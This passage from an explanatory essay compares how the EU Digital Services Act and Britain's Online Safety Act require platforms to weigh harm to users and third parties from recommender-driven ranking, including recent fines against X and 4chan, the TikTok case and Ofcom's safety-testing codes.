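Article 34 requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, and before launching features that are likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must consider how severe and probable each risk is, and how their recommender systems influence it. The risks concern illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and civic discourse, public security, gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Because fundamental rights and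 public security belong to everyone, the assessment also covers risks to people who have never used the service.

Article 35 then requires the companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, which may include testing and adapting their recommender systems. Independent auditors check compliance, and the companies publish their assessments, though they may remove confidential information. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

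Article 34 requires companies to assess the severity and probability of harm, which multiplied together are roughly the h in a harm penalty, but it doesn't require a numerical estimate. A company can describe incitement as a serious risk, list its moderation policies and report how many posts it removed, without estimating how many people its recommendations endanger. The word "proportionate" also doesn't specify how much retention a company must give up. The law requires companies to give harm some weight, but the Commission and the courts will have to decide how much, case by case.

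The Act's provision on damages has the same asymmetry as American law. Article 54 gives "recipients of the service", meaning people who use it, a right to seek compensation. Someone attacked by a radicalised user would normally have to rely on national law instead.

Early enforcement has also concentrated on users. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading account verification, a poor archive of adverts and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and its personalised recommender. That case concerned the well-being of TikTok's users, especially children. The X decision could help third parties indirectly by improving access to data, which outside researchers need to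 study the link between ranking and violence.

### Britain's rules for recommender feeds

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 deals with third parties more explicitly. Its definition of harm includes cases where content leads one person to do something that harms another. Companies must use that definition when they assess the risk from illegal content on their services, and the regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

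Ofcom recommends safety checks in the experiments that platforms use to choose their ranking weights. If a service tests changes to its recommender on real users, and has a medium or high risk of at least two of the kinds of illegal harm that Ofcom lists, it should collect safety measurements during the tests that show whether a change would make users more likely to encounter illegal content. It should consider the results when deciding whether to launch the change. For example, a team that finds a new ranking brings more people back should also check whether it spreads more incitement.

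This is close to what a harm term needs, and it is practical because platforms can measure exposure far more easily than violence. A company can see from a safety measurement how much safety it would give up, but the measurement doesn't set λ, so the company may still launch a change that slightly increases exposure. The measurement also covers only illegal content. Britain bans stirring up racial hatred, which American law largely protects, but much material that encourages contempt for a minority is lawful in both countries.

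Ofcom's codes go further for children. Services have to keep the most harmful material, such as content promoting suicide, out of children's recommended feeds, and make other categories less prominent, including lawful abuse and incitement to hatred. This amounts to a large λ on some lawful content, but the stated purpose is to protect the child who is watching. In June 2025 Ofcom also proposed that platforms keep posts that may be illegal out of everyone's recommendations until a moderator has checked them. This would limit the spread of a call to riot during the hours when it is most dangerous.

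Enforcement is hardest against the sort of site that featured most in the Buffalo attacker's own account. Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to answer information requests, including one for its risk assessment. 4chan refused to pay and, with another forum, had already sued Ofcom in an American court, arguing that British rules cannot override the First Amendment. Large platforms with offices and advertisers in Europe can't ignore regulators so easily. They are also the ones with personalised recommenders, so risk-assessment duties are easiest to enforce on the platforms that optimise for retention.
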